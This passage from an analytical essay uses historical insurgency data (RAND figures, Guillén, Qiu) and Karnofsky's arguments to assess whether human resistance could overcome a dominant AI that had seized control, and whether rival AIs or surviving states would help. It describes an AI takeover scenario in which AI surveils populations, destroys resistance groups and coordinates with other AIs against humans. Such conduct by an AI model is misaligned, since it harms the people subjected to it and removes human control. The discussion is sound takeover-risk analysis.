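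A resistance might also have wider popular support than any past insurgency. Abraham Guillén, a theorist of urban guerrilla war, claimed that insurgents could win even if the government's forces outnumbered them 1,000 to one, as long as 80% of the population supported them. But Guillén was writing about human governments. Popular support helps insurgents partly by depriving the government of informers, and an AI that could watch people directly would need fewer informers.

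Quoting one in 13 as the chance of success for a resistance without allies treats every such movement as if foreign states had examined and rejected it. The figure needs a correction for selection, but the size of that correction is uncertain, and among groups already at war even its direction is not settled. An AI could also find and destroy the most capable groups first. The surviving movements might then be weaker than the ones that sponsors ignored in the past.

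A third view is that we can learn almost nothing from past insurgencies about the chances of a resistance. To estimate them, we would need to know how often insurgents without sponsors beat ordinary incumbents and how much harder or easier it would be to beat an AI. The range of 8% to 48% is a rough answer to the first question, but there are no data on the second.

The RAND data are consistent both with the belief that a dominant AI would be unbeatable and with the belief that it would be easy to sabotage. If the AI's advantages cut a resistance's chances of success by nine tenths, the range would fall to between about 1% and 5%. If the AI instead depended on a few large data centres that human workers could switch off, and this doubled the resistance's chances, the range would be 15% to 96%.

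This third view is the most convincing on the probability of success. Past wars still help us work out what a resistance would need, such as weapons to capture, places to hide and enemies who might desert. Whether an AI would leave any of these within reach depends on how it is built and what it needs from people. Pessimism about resistance may well be justified, but the case for it has to come mainly from evidence about AI.

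### If a rival AI or an unconquered state remains

The historical evidence becomes more relevant if even one independent power survives. That state could offer resisters refuge and weapons, and the AI would have to keep forces ready against it even if it gave them no help. Somalia's invasion of Ethiopia helped Eritrea's rebels by tying down Ethiopian forces.

Such a state might still refuse to help, because an AI that had conquered every other country could retaliate overwhelmingly. Karnofsky also suggests that AI systems could make a deal with a government for help defending territory, so the last independent state might be on the AI's side. If the state did support some rebel groups and not others, the usual selection problem would return, because the groups it turned away would be a poor guide to what rebels can do alone.

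A rival AI would be a more unusual sponsor of human rebels than a foreign government. Karnofsky considers the objection that many governments and companies will have AI, which might create a balance of power. He replies that this would not protect people if the AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. His reply is persuasive only if the AI systems could agree with one another. Two systems competing for the same resources might fight instead, and each could gain by arming human rebels in the other's territory.

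Qiu's model of sponsors who want to drain a rival would fit this situation better than it fits many human wars. Such a sponsor may abandon the rebels once they have served their purpose, as Iran did with the Iraqi Kurds. O'Neill, in another passage quoted by Connable and Libicki, warned that states support insurgents when it suits them and often cut aid or change sides later. A human resistance would have even less hold over an AI sponsor, which would have no voters to answer to and no kin among the rebels. If the resistance won with its help, people might end up ruled by the sponsor instead.
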